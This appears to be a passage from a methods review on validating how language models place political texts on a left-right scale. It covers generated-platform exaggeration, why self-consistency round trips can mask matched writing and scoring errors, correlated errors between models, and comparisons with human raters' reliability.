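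The contradiction mostly disappears once we account for the amount of text. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, measured vocabulary in growing collections of tweets. In small collections the models' vocabulary was usually richer than people's, but in large ones it was poorer. So one generated text can look rich even though a thousand of them look much the same, and someone who reads only a few will miss the repetition. There is a hint of this even in O'Hagan and Schein's examples, where all three left-wing platforms open with "Implement" and a "comprehensive" plan, programme or approach.

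Real politicians are also less consistent than generated platforms. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, argue that political question sets written by models lack diverse viewpoints, and instead collected 250,760 statements by 447 American politicians. In their examples, Joe Biden's position on abortion moves from support for choice without federal funding in 2007 to "unequivocal support for abortion rights" in 2019.

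### Exaggeration

Nudo and colleagues also found that models exaggerate. They had six models play 1,186 real X users who had discussed the 2024 presidential election, and reply to the same tweets those users had answered. In one condition, which is close to asking for text at a given score, a model received only the user's political leaning, as a number between -1 (left) and 1 (right). In the other, it received the user's name, profile text and 30 earlier tweets.

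When DeepSeek's model was given only a user's political leaning, only about 45% of its replies for Republican users were recognisably Republican. Adding the user's earlier tweets raised this to 95%, but it also made the model turn neutral users into partisans, and the neutral share of its replies for them fell from 71% to 13%. The replies became caricatures, with the rainbow emoji appearing nearly 20 times as often as in people's replies and hashtags such as #MAGA up to 10 to 15 times as often. Across the models, right-leaning users were caricatured more than left-leaning ones.

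It is unclear which condition is closer to O'Hagan and Schein's procedure. Their prompt also gives a number, but the list of senators makes that number much more informative. The instruction in Nudo and colleagues' study also limited replies to 100 characters, which leaves little room for policy. The printed platforms show no consistent pattern either. The drugs platform for -1.0 is more extreme than requested, and the right-wing climate platform is, if anything, milder.

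Exaggeration also shows up when models give numbers instead of writing text. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, asked models to place the Democratic and Republican parties on survey scales, and compared the placements with how Democrats and Republicans had placed themselves. They describe the exaggeration with the formula

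$$\text{predicted}_R = (1+\gamma)\,\text{actual}_R - \gamma\,\text{actual}_D$$

where $R$ and $D$ stand for the average positions of Republicans and Democrats, and $\gamma$ is zero if there is no exaggeration. If Republicans average 5 and Democrats 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, a $\gamma$ of 0.5 puts the Republicans at 6. The models exaggerated more than human respondents who made the same predictions. If a model has the same picture of the parties when it writes, its platforms will be too far apart, and the round trip will not reveal it.

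### Speeches and manifestos

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) found that a classifier could tell nine models' social media replies from human ones with 70 to 80% accuracy, even after the researchers had tuned the models' output. Some of these differences will not carry over to policy platforms. Many of the AI replies were identifiable by their emotional tone, which matters less in a list of policies.

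Parliamentary speech is closer. Koniaris, Tsipi and Tsanakas (2025), in *ParliaBench*, had five models write speeches for the UK Parliament, before and after *fine-tuning* (further training) on real ones, and evaluated 27,560 of the results. To measure left-right fit, they averaged the embeddings of real speeches at each position from far left (-6) to far right (+6) and found which average a generated speech was closest to. The speech's score is that similarity multiplied by

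$$1 - \frac{\Delta}{12}$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance between the requested position and the closest one. A speech for the far left that most resembles speeches from the centre therefore loses half its score. Fine-tuning improved the fit in all five models, by between 0.14 and 1.05 standard deviations, so without it the models' speeches for a given position were less like real speeches from that position. No human readers checked the results, and the measure cannot tell a party's favourite phrases from its policies.

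The most direct test of resemblance is to train a program on generated text and see how well it handles real text. Birkenmaier, Roth and Sen (2024), in *From Measurement Instruments to Data*, trained a program to sort sentences from British party manifestos into seven topics, such as the economy or external relations. They replaced a growing share of the 3,500 real training sentences with sentences generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Some prompts gave only the topic's name, while "theory-driven" prompts included the descriptions that the Manifesto Project's human coders use. The table shows the best F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) for each share.

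| Share of generated sentences in training | F1 on real sentences |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0.62 |
| 70% | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.56 |
| 100% | 0.52 |

Generated manifesto sentences appear to be a fair substitute for real ones, at least while some real ones remain. This is only limited support for scoring generated platforms. The best results with only generated sentences came from prompts that had the model rewrite real sentences, so the generated text still depended on real manifestos. The task was also to recognise topics, which is easier to do from vocabulary than placing a text on a left-right scale. In a second experiment, on sexist tweets, performance held up until 70% of the training data was generated, then fell from 0.89 to 0.64 with no real data.

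### What easier text does to a test

Testing a scorer on generated text can overstate its accuracy on real text. In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to rate the political leaning of Facebook posts, after checking it on two sets of statements. The model correctly classified 98% of the generated TwinViews statements as left or right, but only 84.5% of statements derived from a Pew Research Center survey. Zaman and colleagues take both figures as reassurance, but the error rate is nearly eight times as high on the survey statements.

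Fulay and colleagues generated TwinViews by asking GPT-3.5 Turbo for batches of 50 statement pairs that were "left-leaning and right-leaning in nature", and the output is clear-cut. In one pair, the left-leaning statement calls universal basic income "necessary to address income inequality", while the right-leaning one says it discourages work. Fulay and colleagues also report telling the model to keep the two sides similar in style and length, though the prompt they print contains no such instruction. They warn that both the prompt and the model can introduce bias into such data.

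The Pew survey behind the other set, *The Political Values of Harris and Trump Supporters* (2024), covers issues that divide voters and issues on which they agree. The two camps differ sharply on guns, but large majorities of both oppose any cut in Social Security benefits. A statement against such cuts has no obvious side, so a scorer whose answer is marked wrong may not have misread it. The 13.5-point gap therefore has at least two causes, the machine authorship of one set and the unclear partisan side of some positions in the other. To separate them, researchers would need the same positions in politicians' own words and in a model's.

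A simple calculation shows what such a gap could mean. Suppose a scorer is right whenever a text contains an obvious partisan marker, and guesses otherwise. If a share $m$ of the texts has a marker, its accuracy is

$$m + \frac{1-m}{2}$$

An accuracy of 98% then means that 96% of the TwinViews statements have a marker, and 84.5% means that 69% of the Pew statements do. The scorer is equally good in both cases, so the difference in accuracy comes from the texts.

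The effect is worse for fine distinctions. In the previous section's example, errors of 1.5 points gave a correlation of 0.97 across the parties and 0.71 within one party. If the same model's errors grew to 4 points on real platforms, the correlation across parties would fall to 0.83, which would still look good, but the correlation within one party would fall to 0.35.

Stereotyped writing can also make a scorer look worse than it is, because even a perfect scorer will give similar scores to platforms as alike as the two on drug policy. Stereotypes therefore tend to raise the correlation across the parties and lower it within each party.

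How much this matters depends on what the scores are for. A researcher rating the slant of a chatbot's answers should test the scorer on generated text, preferably from that chatbot. If the scorer will rate real candidates' platforms, a test on generated ones probably overstates its accuracy.

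## Agreement of a model with itself: internal consistency

In a round trip, a model writes text for a requested score and then scores that text. If the two scores match, the model's writing is consistent with its scoring. O'Hagan and Schein call this "internal consistency", though psychologists use that term for a different measure.

### Internal consistency in psychological testing

A psychological test is internally consistent if people who score high on one question tend to score high on the others. The usual statistic is *Cronbach's alpha*:

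$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_T^2}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of questions, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the answers to question $i$, and $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of people's total scores. When people who give high answers to one question also tend to give high answers to the others, the totals vary much more than the answers to any one question.

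Suppose four people answer three questions on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right):

| Person | Taxes | Guns | Immigration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| Variance | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 14.5 |

The question variances add up to 5.5, so alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 5.5/14.5), or 0.93. If the researcher replaces the immigration question with one about jazz, and the answers are 3, 5, 1 and 3, the variance of the totals drops to 6.5 and alpha drops to 0.12.

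Researchers could calculate alpha for generated platforms by treating the 18 issues as questions and each requested score as a person, though O'Hagan and Schein do not report this. Alpha would show whether a politician requested at -6 is scored as left-wing on every issue. It would not show whether the returned scores match the requested ones, because it would stay the same if a scorer halved every number.

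Alpha is also easy to inflate. With 18 issues of equal variance and a correlation of only 0.2 between each pair, alpha is 0.82, which is good by common rules of thumb. A scorer that gave every Democratic platform -6 and every Republican platform 6 on every issue would reach an alpha of 1.

### Why a perfect round trip can hide an error

Let $f(x)$ be the true position of the platform a model writes when prompted for position $x$. The true position is where people who know American politics would place the platform. Let $g(t)$ be the score the model gives to a text whose true position is $t$. The model's score for its own platform is then $g(f(x))$.

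The platforms are accurate if $f(x) = x$, and the scoring is accurate if $g(t) = t$. The round trip tests neither. It only tests whether

$$g(f(x)) = x$$

and this holds whenever $g$ is the inverse of $f$, that is, whenever scoring undoes whatever writing did.

Suppose a model asked for a platform at position $x$ writes one at $f(x) = 0.5x - 1$, which is half as extreme as requested and then a point further left. Solving $t = 0.5x - 1$ for $x$ gives the inverse, $g(t) = 2t + 2$. If the model scores texts with $g$, then when asked for a platform at +4, it writes one at 0.5 × 4 − 1 = +1 and scores it at 2 × 1 + 2 = +4.

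| Requested score | True position of the platform | Returned score |
|---|---|---|
| -8 | -5 | -8 |
| -4 | -3 | -4 |
| 0 | -1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 |

The requested and returned scores have a correlation of 1, a slope of 1 and a mean error of 0. But the platforms are on average 2.6 points away from their requested positions, and the one requested at +8 is moderate.

The argument does not depend on this particular $f$. If $f(x) = -x$, the model reverses left and right, so it writes a left-wing platform for +4, scores it +4, and passes the consistency test. Any reader would notice that reversal but could easily miss the distortion in the table, because it is hard to tell by eye whether a platform belongs at +1 or +4.

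Scoring can undo errors in the writing because both errors can have the same cause. Suppose the training text leads a model to associate +4 with tax credits and light regulation, which knowledgeable readers would place at +1. The model then writes such a platform when asked for +4, and also scores such a platform +4. The shared list of senators has the same effect, as the example of a misplaced Joe Donnelly showed. Errors in what the model has learned about politics therefore tend to cancel out, while random errors, and errors that affect only writing or only scoring, do not.

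The round trip does test whether $f$ produces distinguishable texts for different requests. If a model writes the same platform for -1 and for -6, no scorer can recover both numbers. This is roughly what happened with the two drugs platforms, which both scored -6. But the texts need not differ in policy, since a consistent difference in tone or length would also distinguish them.

Translators have a similar problem with back-translation, in which a text is translated into another language and back, then compared with the original. Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, describes early research in which a bad translation of "tit for tat" came back perfect. He also planted errors, such as "should" in place of "must", in translations of farm machinery manuals in 24 languages, and had a small language model translate the passages back into English. After he trained the model on the manufacturer's other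 manuals, its translation quality scores rose, but its back-translations no longer revealed many of the errors that had been visible before, especially the weakened obligations.

Presumably the trained model had learned the usual wording of such manuals and reproduced it regardless of what the translation said. A scorer can likewise give a platform the score that such texts usually get, regardless of what the platform says. Oksanen had more success with a separate model that he trained to read the English original and the translation side by side. It detected most of the planted errors but was weak at detecting changed units.

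### Checks that use something outside the model

Scoring texts by real politicians, whose positions are known from other evidence, tests $g$ alone because $f$ is not involved. Suppose the scorer from the example receives two real platforms with true positions of -4 and +4 and returns -6 and +10. It doubles each position and adds 2 points. A researcher can then correct the round trip. A returned score of +4 means a true position of +1, so the writing missed the requested position by 3 points. In practice this takes more than two texts, because scores are noisy and the distortion may not be linear.

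Human raters can place the generated platforms directly, which measures $f$. They have their own biases, but these are less likely to be the exact inverse of the model's writing errors.

A second, independent model can score the platforms. If the first model was asked for a platform at +4 but wrote one that belongs at +1, a perfect scorer would return +1, and the 3-point gap would be the whole error. This is the cheapest of these checks because it needs no human labour.

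*Framing the Narrative* (2026) uses a more careful version of the previous design. Models write answers of up to 50 words on political subjects, and three other models (Gemma 3 27B, Command A and Llama 4 Scout) each rate an answer's stance on a five-point scale. The judges do not know which model wrote an answer or under which experimental condition. The final score is the median of the three ratings, and human annotators check a subset.

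The median protects against one judge whose rating is far from the others. If the judges rate an answer 2, 2 and 5, the result is 2. The median does not help if all three lean the same way, and in that case the human check is more important than the number of judges.

A check by a second model is hardly independent when the two models are closely related. Fulay and colleagues, for example, used GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct to check a random sample of statements that a related GPT-3.5 model had generated, which comes close to having a model check its own output.

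### Why a second model only partly helps

Models from different companies are trained on much of the same public text, so they may share errors. Suppose a second model has most of the first one's distortion and scores texts by $g_2(t) = 1.75t + 1.5$. It gives a score of 3.25 to the platform with a requested score of +4 and a true position of +1. The two models differ by 0.75 points, while the platform's true position is 3 points from the requested score. A gap between models is a sign of error, but the error can be much larger than the gap.

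Several studies have measured how often models make the same mistakes, though not on political scoring. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. With three wrong options, random wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Two related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. Agreement was higher for models from the same developer, but also for more accurate models. So choosing the best available model as the second scorer doesn't make its errors independent of the first scorer's, and may make them more similar.

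Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions. On the 4,264 items that both models answered, they shared 159 errors that each model made consistently. This is about 3.5 times the 45 or so shared errors the researchers would expect if the models failed independently. Differences in question difficulty explain part of the excess, because even unrelated models would tend to fail on the hard questions.

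*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) avoids some of this difficulty by testing whether two models that both answer a question incorrectly choose the same wrong option more often than their general habits would predict. GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some errors, which they made with high confidence. But the test covered only 46 questions, and one comparison, based on 12 shared errors, was not statistically significant.

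*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 among the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. However, this measure overstates how alike the models are. The paper calculates error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, so an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief.

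Together, the studies make it likely that models from different companies share errors, but they don't establish how much the errors overlap for left-right scores. A second model is still worth using because it can expose errors peculiar to the first, and any large disagreement needs explaining. Close agreement is much weaker evidence that the scores are valid, particularly since Rozado found that most conversational models lean the same way politically.

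### Why failing is more informative than passing

All this might suggest that the round trip is an empty test, but models often fail to agree with themselves.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) had nine models each write five true and five false examples of 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. This produced 2,880 texts. In a separate query, the same model judged whether each text was an example of the concept. *Incoherence* is the share of judgments that didn't match the kind of example the model had been asked to write, multiplied by two, so that 0 means no contradictions and 1 means the model agreed with itself no more often than chance.

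Incoherence ranged from 0.02 to 0.64 according to the paper's text, although the lowest value in its table is 0.03, for OpenAI's o3-mini. The average across models was 0.22. GPT-4o had the highest score, which means it contradicted itself on 32% of its own examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.61 overall, and its score of 1.04 on game theory was slightly worse than chance.

GPT-4o is the successor of GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote and scored the political platforms, so GPT-4 Turbo's good results in scoring its own platforms were not guaranteed. The comparison is loose, however, because the study tested defined concepts with yes-or-no answers rather than positions on a scale. Incoherence was also much lower for psychological biases (0.12 on average) than for game theory (0.31), and judging ideology is probably more like judging a person's thinking from a description than like checking a payoff matrix.

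Models that reason at length before answering mostly had low incoherence (0.03 for o3-mini, 0.04 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.16 for o1-mini). If this holds for platforms, a round trip will succeed more often with a current model than it did with GPT-4 Turbo, and success will be less informative.

A later study suggests the matter is less settled. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, gave ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, twelve tests in which a model produces something and then judges it. Agreement still varied a lot between models and tests. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.89 when the models judged their own valid examples of a concept and 0.67 for their own invalid ones.

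Mancoridis and Hitzig also found that models that agreed with themselves more repeated more medical mistakes from a set confirmed by physicians, even after controlling for the models' medical knowledge. This is a reason not to choose a scorer by its round-trip performance. But the finding comes from comparing only ten models, and within a single model, greater self-agreement on a medical concept did not predict more mistakes on it. The link also weakened considerably when the researchers left out one test, which checks whether a model endorses a correct answer with incomplete reasoning. Some of the self-agreement could be a tendency to say yes, which would matter less in a round trip, where the answer is a number.

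Zhang and colleagues provide figures on how informative it is to pass or fail a consistency check. They asked each finance question in several versions, for example reworded, translated or with the options reordered, and measured how consistent the answers were. The numbers below are calculated from their counts of 23,170 observations.

| Answers | Share of observations | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
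| Consistent | 89.7% | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 10.3% | 33.7% |
| All | 100% | 8.7% |

Inconsistent answers were wrong about four times as often as the average answer, so inconsistency was a strong sign of error. Consistent answers were only mildly reassuring, and there were so many more of them that they still contained 60% of all the errors. In 78% of those errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question, so repeating the question would not have exposed them.

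Unlike exam questions, platforms have no correct answer, and reversing a task is different from rewording a question. But the same asymmetry should apply. If a model writes a platform for -1.0 and then scores it -6.0, it has made a mistake in at least one of the two steps. If it scores the platform -1.0, both steps may be right, or both may be wrong in matching ways.

### Scoring senators by their names and by their tweets

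O'Hagan and Schein also tested self-agreement on text the model did not write. GPT-3.5 Turbo had already scored the members of the 114th Senate by name. The researchers drew 250 tweets at random for each senator, had the same model score them one by one, and compared each senator's average tweet score with the score for the senator's name.

This is a harder test than the round trip. The senator or the senator's staff wrote the tweets, so the model's idea of the senator can't influence their content. If the model had a mistaken view of the senator's politics, the tweets could contradict it. The two scores are still not fully independent, because both depend on the same model's understanding of left and right, and the model may have seen some of the tweets during training.

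They tried three prompts:

1. The model scores every tweet and returns only the number.
2. The model first decides whether a tweet is ideological, and scores it only if it is.
3. The model does the same, but explains its reasoning before it gives the score.

All three prompts contained four example tweets. For instance, one in favour of free college had a score of -2.0, and one praising trade schools had 0.0. The prompts also included the five previous tweets with the scores the model had given them, to keep the scale consistent.

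Filtering out tweets that aren't ideological matters because senators also tweet about football and local festivals. If 80% of a senator's tweets score 0 and the rest score -3, the average is -0.6, which makes the senator look like a centrist. Without the filter, the scores for the five senators whom O'Hagan and Schein examined closely centred on 0.

With the third prompt, the correlation between tweet scores and name scores was 0.94 across all senators. Among Republicans alone it was much lower:

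| Prompt | Correlation among Republicans |
|---|---|
| All tweets | 0.29 |
| Ideological tweets only | 0.0 |
| Ideological tweets, with reasoning | 0.47 |

So most of the 0.94 comes from telling the parties apart. Even with the best prompt, the correlation among Republicans is only 0.47, which means the name scores account for about 22% of the variance in their tweet scores.

The filter without reasoning eliminated the relationship. O'Hagan and Schein suggest that ideology in Republicans' tweets is diffuse and takes more inference to detect, which fits Vafa and colleagues' earlier finding that word counts separate Democrats better than Republicans. But with only 54 Republican senators, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.02 to 0.52 for a correlation of 0.29, and 0.23 to 0.65 for one of 0.47. The third prompt's advantage over the first could be partly luck, and a researcher who keeps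 the best of three prompts will tend to overestimate how well it works.

The results for tweets are almost the reverse of those for the platforms. In the round trip, the correlations were high among Republicans and weak among Democrats on some issues. With tweets, the two scores matched closely for Democrats and poorly for Republicans. The reason is uncertain because several things changed between the experiments, including the model and the kind of text. One possibility, which follows from the derivation above, is that GPT-4 Turbo had learned clear patterns for what a moderate and a hard-line Republican would propose. Its own platforms may have fit those patterns better than the tweets of real Republicans did.

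### Consistent order, wrong levels

In their study of how much Japanese and South Korean parties emphasise different issues, Attia and Chudziak found something like the hypothetical distortion $f$ in the derivation. They could measure self-agreement and accuracy on the same questions because the Manifesto Project's coding provides the true answers.

| Task | Models correct | Best constant answer |
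|---|---|---|
| Name the party that emphasises an issue most | 58.1% | 22.2% |
| Name the party that emphasises it least | 48.3% | 27.8% |
| Give one party's level of emphasis, out of four | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Give the level to within one step | 58.8% | 80.7% |

Attia and Chudziak measured self-agreement by comparing a model's answers from separate conversations. For example, suppose a model rates welfare as a core priority for party A, a moderate focus for B, and a minor mention for C and D. Its answers are consistent if it also picks A when asked which of the four emphasises welfare most.

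The models agreed with themselves in 86.2% of cases on which party had the most emphasis and in 77.5% on which had the least. A random choice among four parties would agree at least a quarter of the time, and more often when parties tie. For example, if C and D tie for the least emphasis, either counts as a match. The study had only 80 comparable cases, so the 95% interval for the first figure runs from 77% to 92%. Even so, the models agreed with themselves far more often than they placed a party correctly.

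Models tended to overstate how much priority parties gave an issue. They called it a moderate or core priority 72.2% of the time, when this was true in only 33.7% of cases. Yet they mostly preserved the order among the parties. In the 36 cases where a model's own levels singled out one party as highest, it was the right party 52.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% when the researchers asked the model directly, a difference well within chance. Only 24.3% of the levels behind those orderings were correct. If a model rates every party too high by about the same amount, it will still agree with itself about which party is highest, so a consistency check will not reveal the error.

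The study also supports the view that inconsistency is informative. When the prompt included the true levels, self-agreement rose to 96.8% for the highest party and 96.9% for the lowest, so some of the earlier contradictions probably came from missing knowledge. Only the improvement for the lowest party remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

These results don't transfer directly to scoring platforms. They concern emphasis rather than left-right position, and the models had to answer from memory without any text. A scorer has the whole platform in the prompt, so it could do much better on levels. The researchers also left out one of the ten issues, "Economic Goals", because the Manifesto Project uses it as a leftover category. A party with a detailed economic programme gets a low percentage there, but the models confidently gave such parties a high one.

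One finding does carry over, because it concerns how researchers read the replies. Attia and Chudziak asked the models to finish with a tagged line, such as "MOST:" followed by a party's name. They also ran the same questions without the tag and used a program that looked for a word like "most" and took the nearest party name. Measured self-agreement for the highest party dropped from 86.2% to 58.0%. In 24.6% of replies, the program concluded that the same party emphasised an issue both most and least, which is impossible. The accuracy of the levels hardly changed (20.7% compared with 22.4%), so the models were probably answering about as well without the tag.

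A round trip carries the same risk, and the list of senators adds to it by encouraging replies full of numbers. If a model writes that a platform falls between Donnelly at -2.5 and Warren at -7.5 and deserves a -4, a program that takes the first number will record -2.5. If the requested score was -2.5, that error would look like a perfect match. In their third prompt for tweets, O'Hagan and Schein had the model end its reply with "Score:" and the number, which makes such mistakes easy to avoid.

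## Agreement with human readers

Generated platforms have no roll call votes or campaign donations to compare with their scores, as senators do, so the main outside check is to have people read the platforms and say where they stand. These judgments also come close to measuring the construct directly, if left-right position means where people who know American politics would place someone with those views.

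Human ratings can also separate writing errors from scoring errors. One of the drugs platforms printed by O'Hagan and Schein was written to a requested score of -1.0 but was scored at -6.0. If readers placed it at -5.0 on average, the writing missed by 4 points and the scoring by 1. No published study appears to have collected such ratings for platforms written to a requested score. The evidence comes from similar tasks, where people rated politicians' tweets, party manifestos, arguments from television debates and models' answers to political questions.

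### Asking and averaging

*Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging* (Le Mens and Gallego, 2025) compared models with people on several kinds of political text. It uses the same method as the sentence scoring in *JEV versus LLMs*. A model scores each tweet or sentence from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right), or replies "NA", and the researcher averages the scores for a longer text. The prompt for tweets doesn't define left and right or list any scored politicians.

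Their main test used 900 tweets by members of Congress. In November 2023 they recruited 597 US residents through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants, and each person rated 30 tweets. The participants used a slider to answer the same question as the models. They saw only the text, without the politician's name or party. Each tweet received about 20 responses, and its benchmark score is the average of the numerical ones. One tweet received no numerical rating, which left 899.

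The table shows how closely several models' scores correlated with the average human rating. The last row is for an older kind of model, a BERT classifier that Le Mens and Gallego trained on about a million congressional tweets to tell the parties apart.

| Scorer | Tweets scored | All tweets | Democratic tweets | Republican tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 469 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
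| GPT-4o | 557 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4 | 614 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3 70B | 705 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3 8B | 891 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 840 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| BERT classifier | 899 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote and scored O'Hagan and Schein's platforms, has the highest overall correlation. Its within-party correlations are lower but still substantial, so its scores reflect more than party affiliation.

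The rows are not strictly comparable, because each model skipped different tweets. GPT-4 Turbo returned "NA" for almost half of the tweets. This was sensible, because people also found those tweets less political, giving them 12.6 numerical ratings on average, compared with 19.1 for the tweets it scored. But a model that skips the hard cases gets a better correlation than one that attempts them all. This matters less for platforms, which are always political.

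GPT-3.5 Turbo's row suggests that a model's consistency with itself is a poor guide to its agreement with human readers. O'Hagan and Schein compared the model's scores for senators' tweets with its scores for the senators' names, and the two matched well among Democrats and poorly among Republicans. Here, the model's scores match people's well on Republican tweets and poorly on Democratic ones. The comparison is rough, since one study averaged 250 tweets per senator and the other looked at single tweets.

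### Texts the models had not seen

The tweets come from the 118th Congress, which began in January 2023. The training data of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo ended in September 2021, so neither model can have seen them. A model that has seen a tweet might associate it with its author and score the author's reputation instead of the wording. GPT-4o's data ran to October 2023 and that of GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B to December 2023, so those models may have seen some of the tweets. Of the high results, GPT-4's 0.90 is therefore the least likely to be affected by this problem, and it is only slightly below GPT-4 Turbo's 0.94.

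The other texts with human ratings offer less protection against the texts and ratings having been in a model's training data. Le Mens and Gallego used language models to score 18 British manifestos from 1987 to 2010, which *JEV versus LLMs* also used. They scored each sentence, separately for economic and social policy, and compared the averages with political scientists' codings. The best models came about as close to the experts as crowd workers did, both overall and within each party. But the manifestos are old and public, as are the experts' codings, which come from a 2016 study, so the training data may have included both. Le Mens and Gallego think that most likely nobody trained the models specifically for this task. That is reasonable, but familiarity with the texts could still help the models match the experts.

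The final set, also used in *JEV versus LLMs*, is 36 European Parliament speeches on coal subsidies, given in ten languages. The models were given some background to the debate and scored each sentence in its original language, from "anti-subsidy" to "pro-subsidy". The benchmark averaged the ratings of six groups of crowd workers, each of which read a different translation of the speeches. The groups' ratings correlated with one another at between 0.92 and 0.96, and the best models, led by GPT-4o, agreed with the benchmark about as closely.

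When the models received a whole manifesto in one prompt instead of scoring it sentence by sentence, their overall correlation with expert opinion was about as high for economic policy but lower for social policy, and the within-party correlations fell. The human coders had also worked sentence by sentence, and Le Mens and Gallego suspect that agreement is higher when models and people follow the same procedure. A model in the round trip scores the whole platform at once, so people should rate whole platforms too.

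### How high agreement can go

Human ratings contain errors of their own. Suppose that the average rating $h$ of a text is the value $t$ on which a very large group of readers would settle, plus a random error $e$. The reliability of the ratings is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between texts:

$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{var}(t)}{\operatorname{var}(t)+\operatorname{var}(e)}$$

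A perfect scorer would return $t$ for every text, but its correlation with the ratings $h$ would be only $\sqrt{\rho}$ because the errors in $h$ are unpredictable. If the scorer is also noisy, with reliability $\rho_m$, the limit drops to $\sqrt{\rho\,\rho_m}$, which equals $\rho$ when the scorer and the ratings are equally reliable.

Researchers can estimate $\rho$ by splitting the raters at random into two halves and correlating the halves' average ratings. Each half contains only half of the raters, so the result is too low. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this. It gives the reliability of an average of $k$ ratings when a single rating has reliability $\rho_1$:

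$$\rho_k = \frac{k\,\rho_1}{1+(k-1)\rho_1}$$

For half-samples, $k$ is 2 and $\rho_1$ is the correlation between the halves. Le Mens and Gallego made 1,000 such splits for the tweets and averaged the results. The limits in the table are the square roots of their figures.

| Tweets | Reliability of the ratings | Highest correlation to expect | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
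| Democratic | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Republican | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

When tweets from both parties are pooled, GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with the human ratings is almost as high as the reliability of those ratings allows. Within each party, it is well below that limit, so noise in the human ratings explains only part of the lower correlations there. These comparisons are approximate because the reliabilities refer to all 899 tweets, and the models scored only some of them.

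Individual readers' scores are much noisier than the averages. Scores from two randomly chosen participants correlated at about 0.55 on tweets from both parties, but only at about 0.20 on Democratic tweets and 0.25 on Republican ones. One person's opinion about which of two Democrats is further left is therefore weak evidence, even when that person is a researcher reading the platforms alone.

A model can agree with a person better than another person does because its scores resemble an average opinion. Averages contain less random error than individual ratings, so the model can do this without special insight into that person. GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.70 with a single participant's ratings, which was as good as the average of seven other participants. The scores did as well as the average of six people on Democratic tweets and four on Republican tweets.

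A model's agreement with human readers can look worse than it is if we ignore how often the readers agree with each other. *Mitigating Bias in RAG (2025)* had three people label political documents as left, centre or right, and tested five models as replacements. The best model agreed with the people 62.7% of the time, while the people agreed with each other only 64.0% of the time. These similar figures don't show that the model is as good as a person, because its disagreements could all lean left, whereas people's may scatter in both directions.

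### Arguments from *Question Time*

In *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) used the same thirty episodes of the BBC's *Question Time* as Herbold and colleagues. They had 22 models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.5, score each of 23,228 arguments five times from 0 (left) to 100 (right), or "NA" if the argument had no political content. More than 1,500 crowd workers then checked samples of the results in two stages.

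In the first stage, people only decided whether an argument was political. Robinson and colleagues chose 800 arguments on which a group of 12 models was confident and 200 on which it was divided. Three people labelled each one.

They measured agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same labels were distributed at random. Suppose two people label ten arguments. Both call six of them political and two not political, and they disagree about the other two, so $D_o$ is 0.2. Of their 20 labels, 14 are "political" and 6 are "not political". Two of these labels drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or 0.44, so alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.44, or 0.55. If both had called eight arguments political and they had disagreed about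 the other two, they would still have agreed on 80%, but alpha would be −0.06, because almost every label would be "political" and chance alone would produce that much agreement.

| Agreement | 800 clear cases | 200 ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|
| Among people | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Among models | 0.58 | -0.05 |
| Between people's majority label and a model (median) | 0.42 | below 0 |

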